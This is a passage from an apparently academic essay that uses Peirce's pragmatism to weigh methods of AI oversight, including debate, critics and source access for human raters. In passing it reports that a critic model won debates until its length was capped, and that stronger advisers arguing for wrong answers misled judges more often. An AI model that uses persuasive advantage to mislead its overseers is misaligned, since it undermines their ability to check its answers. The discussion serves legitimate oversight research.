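| With sources | 91 | 100 |

Ideal inquiry includes both criticism and evidence, and raters get the best results when they have both. They get the worst results with a critic but no sources of evidence, even though this is closer to an ideal inquirer's situation than working alone.

The invented critic resembles the one in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, which won nearly every time until they limited how much it could write. Forced consensus among copies of one model is another real case. Agreement is part of the ideal, but the copies lacked the different points of view that might have made their agreement worth having. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a third case, from earlier work in which judges heard a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Stronger advisers made the judges less accurate, because the judges agreed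 with them more often. Without an opponent, a better-informed adviser can mislead people more effectively.

None of this shows that improvements usually do harm. Debate helped the human judges in both studies, and sources may well help raters who use them. The pragmatist can also reply that Peirce would never have trusted a procedure just because it resembled an ideal. He would have tried it, watched for mistakes and changed it, which is how Kenton and colleagues arrived at their word limit. She can therefore keep claiming that rating procedures are improving, as long as she supports the claim with results for each combination of conditions.

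Those results have to come from questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues could measure accuracy because a program supplied the right answer to each problem, and Carro and colleagues could because they had written the true and false claims themselves. On unsettled questions, developers have to assume that a combination that worked elsewhere will work again. This assumption is reasonable for a new mathematics problem of the same kind, but much less so for a long summary or a research plan, where a judge may not know which objections to check.
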